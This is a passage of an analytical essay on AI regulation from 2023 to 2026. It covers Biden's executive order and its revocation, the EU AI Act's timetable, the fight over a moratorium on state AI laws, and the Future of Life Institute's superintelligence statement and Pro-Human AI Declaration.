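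Five days later, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which addressed both agendas without waiting for Congress. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, worker displacement and weakened competition alongside risks to national security. The body of the order covers these subjects in separate sections and treats them quite differently.

The frontier section placed duties on companies. It applied to what the order calls dual-use foundation models. Covington (2023) quotes the order's definition, which covers models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and can perform tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers had to tell the government how they protected the models' weights and what happened when testers tried to make the models do something dangerous. Owners of large computing clusters had to report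 those too. According to Brownstein, a law firm, whether a company had to report would depend on computing power until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions.

The interim threshold was 10^26 operations for most models, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold partly addressed the case of a small program for designing viruses, which neither the white paper nor the zero-trust framework clearly covered. No company needed permission to release anything. The president relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The act gave him a basis for demanding information, but not an obvious basis for requiring licences.

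The order addressed present harm mostly by giving instructions to officials. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers who use AI and guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, and the housing department had to explain how existing law applies to tenant screening. This advice created no new rules for private employers. The strongest protections covered the government's own software. A follow-up memo in March 2024 required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, and to stop using it if it did not meet minimum standards by that December.

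President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the basis for the companies' reporting duties. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. On 23 January, Trump told officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the order (Federal Register, 2025). In April, the White House replaced the memo on the government's own software with one that kept some of the safeguards.

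The two agendas fared differently after that. The government's institute for testing frontier models survived under a new name, and in 2026 Trump set up the voluntary framework for assessing such models. But on discrimination, he told agencies to abandon disparate impact. Although one order had covered both subjects, a later president could keep either without the other.

### The EU's separate tracks and their timetable

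The European Union put both agendas into a statute, the AI Act, which is much harder to revoke. The Act bans some practices, regulates others according to what people use the AI for, and regulates general-purpose models according to the models' own characteristics.

| Part of the Act | What triggers it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A use listed in Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025; two further bans since 2 December 2026 |
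| General-purpose models | Developing a model that can perform many tasks; extra duties if it poses systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Use in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, policing or border control | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI as a safety component in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery or lifts | From 2 August 2028 |

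The high-risk track matters most to a rejected job applicant. Before selling hiring software, a vendor will have to set up a risk management system, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. In most cases the vendor will assess its own compliance, but it must do so before the sale. These requirements are closer to the zero-trust framework's third principle than Colorado's new law is, because Colorado requires no test of fairness.

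Both tracks apply when a vendor builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model. The Act requires the model's developer to give the vendor enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. This partly addresses a 2023 complaint by Kak and colleagues that such vendors could not inspect the models they relied on, though documentation is a poor substitute for access to the training data.

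An amending law of July 2026 postponed most high-risk rules, which had been due to start one year after the duties for general-purpose models. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, less than a week before the original deadline. The high-risk rules for listed uses now start more than two years after the general-purpose duties. Those for products start three years after, based on the dates in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. According to Orrick, the law also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

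Europe's bans took effect first, and several of them concern present harm. But an accountability group could fairly say that Europe then regulated the largest models while job applicants were still waiting for protection. That delay had little to do with extreme risk. Standards for hiring, policing and border control take longer to write than a disclosure duty for a few developers, and many more companies had a reason to lobby against them. A legislature can therefore adopt both agendas in one law and still apply the easier parts first.

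### The campaign against a moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into a budget bill. The ban threatened both agendas because states were the main source of new American rules on discrimination by software and on frontier models. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) reports that more than 140 organisations wrote to House leaders on 19 May. The organisations warned in a single sentence about rents set by algorithm, civil rights violations, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons.

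EPIC (2025) signed the letter that Demand Progress (2025) organised against the ban. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the ban "a gift to Big Tech" that would let companies keep building discriminatory systems. The signatories wrote that the bill contained other provisions "on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other".

Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, replied that the broadest laws, in California and Colorado, mostly required companies to disclose their use of AI, and that others dealt with narrow abuses such as political deepfakes. Her description understated Colorado's 2024 act, which also required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Leadership Conference listed that act among the laws the ban would disable.

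Republican Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for some laws. Accountable Tech, the NAACP, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also opposed this version. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Axios (2025) reported.

The campaigners deserve only part of the credit. Opponents of the ban also included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Axios reports that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, while others objected that the ban put popular internet grants at risk. These senators could oppose the ban without sharing EPIC's concerns about discrimination or the Future of Life Institute's concerns about superintelligence.

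That autumn, supporters of a ban tried to attach it to a defence spending bill. More than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress, and the AI Now Institute signed the November letter that Demand Progress (2025) published. Congress again left the ban out.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. By then Colorado had replaced its act, after xAI and the Justice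 Department sued over it, so no court ruled on the question.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Groups could oppose a ban on state laws without agreeing on what the states should do. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute sought agreement on a specific policy with its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

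*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the statement's first signatories Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Despite this broad support, the statement's content is narrow. Its preamble mentions lost jobs and civil liberties, but the ban would apply only to systems that do not yet exist, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a résumé screener.

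The Future of Life Institute's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much broader in scope. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January, and the coalition announced it on 4 March. Its 33 principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and corporate responsibility.

The principles go further on extreme risk than the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. The principles repeat the ban on superintelligence, require an off-switch for powerful systems, and forbid designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down. Highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control would need an independent review before development, a requirement similar to a development licence.

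Several principles on present harm resemble the zero-trust framework:

- Companies must test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, "like drugs".
- Developers and the organisations that use their systems are liable for defects and inadequate safety controls.
- People can have their personal data deleted, even from training sets.
- AI may not exploit data about a person's mental or emotional state.
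- Governments should avoid AI monopolies, though the declaration does not propose breaking up any company.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, although the subject was central in 2023, and none specifically addresses face recognition, predictive policing or the pay of data labellers. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American union federation's technology arm, tried to address some of these omissions in a supplement printed with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute supports the "spirit" of the principles, warns against "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes", and asks for stronger bargaining rights and protection of workers' civil rights. The other signatories did not have to endorse the supplement.

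The coalition's political breadth may explain the omission. Bannon's allies in the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact cases, while many of the progressive signatories wanted more of them. Protecting children from manipulative chatbots caused no comparable division. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published an account of the drafting.

### Who signed, and who did not

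By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. The organisations include Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Encode, and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful models. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, also signed. The total overstates the number of influential groups. The April 2026 list includes a travel website and several very small businesses, and some organisations appear twice, including the French Center for AI Safety.

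The AI Now Institute, EPIC and Accountable Tech, which together wrote the zero-trust framework, were not on that list, and neither was DAIR. The largest attempt to unite the two agendas therefore lacked all four, at least in its first weeks. Their absence does not prove that they refused, since they may not have been invited or may not sign declarations of this kind. A lack of personal connections does not explain it either. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, signed as president of the Signal Foundation, and Marc Rotenberg, who co-founded EPIC, signed as founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

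The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters, published as *New Poll* (2026). In it, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was a consensus that it was safe, and 72% wanted AI companies to bear legal responsibility for harm. The similar figures suggest that most voters do not see the two agendas as rivals.

In the headline result, 80% preferred the declaration's approach and 10% preferred fast development with light regulation. This result is less informative because the first option combined human control, child protection, privacy and accountability. A respondent who cared about only one of these had to accept the rest or choose a statement that offered none of them. The published results also include no question about discrimination.

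### From principles to a statute

Many objections to such alliances come from people inside them. After the 2025 moratorium fight, Kak told a reporter that the coalition for regulating AI had become much broader. She said its members could easily agree on what they did not want, but the harder question was "What is it that we do want?" The AI Now Institute reproduced her remarks.

The declaration is a partial and loose answer to her. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. The Project Liberty Institute noted when it signed that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy. Those are two of the subjects on which the accountability groups had the most detailed demands. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, also signed, although in November 2025 he had announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence".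 He may believe that his project satisfies the conditions, or that it is not the kind of superintelligence the principle forbids. A statute would need a definition that settled whether such a project was allowed.

White House officials and technology executives accuse the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

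The coalition faced a more practical test in Congress and held together against a bill that threatened all its members. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had received the October 2023 letter, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer groups also objected, and Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) says they expected the draft to end state enforcement. The month before, the Future of Life Institute and Encode had joined the teachers' union in a letter against overriding state laws, which the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published.

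The two representatives' FRONTIER Act could divide it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Colorado could therefore keep its rules for employers, while New York might be unable to strengthen its duties for frontier developers. A civil-rights group might accept that bargain more readily than Encode would.

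In November, Trahan proposed avoiding this conflict by making the federal law a minimum and letting states keep any law that protected people better. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so her version has a reasonable chance there. But someone would have to decide which law was more protective. If the federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required reports within 72 hours but no audits, the two sides of the coalition might well disagree.
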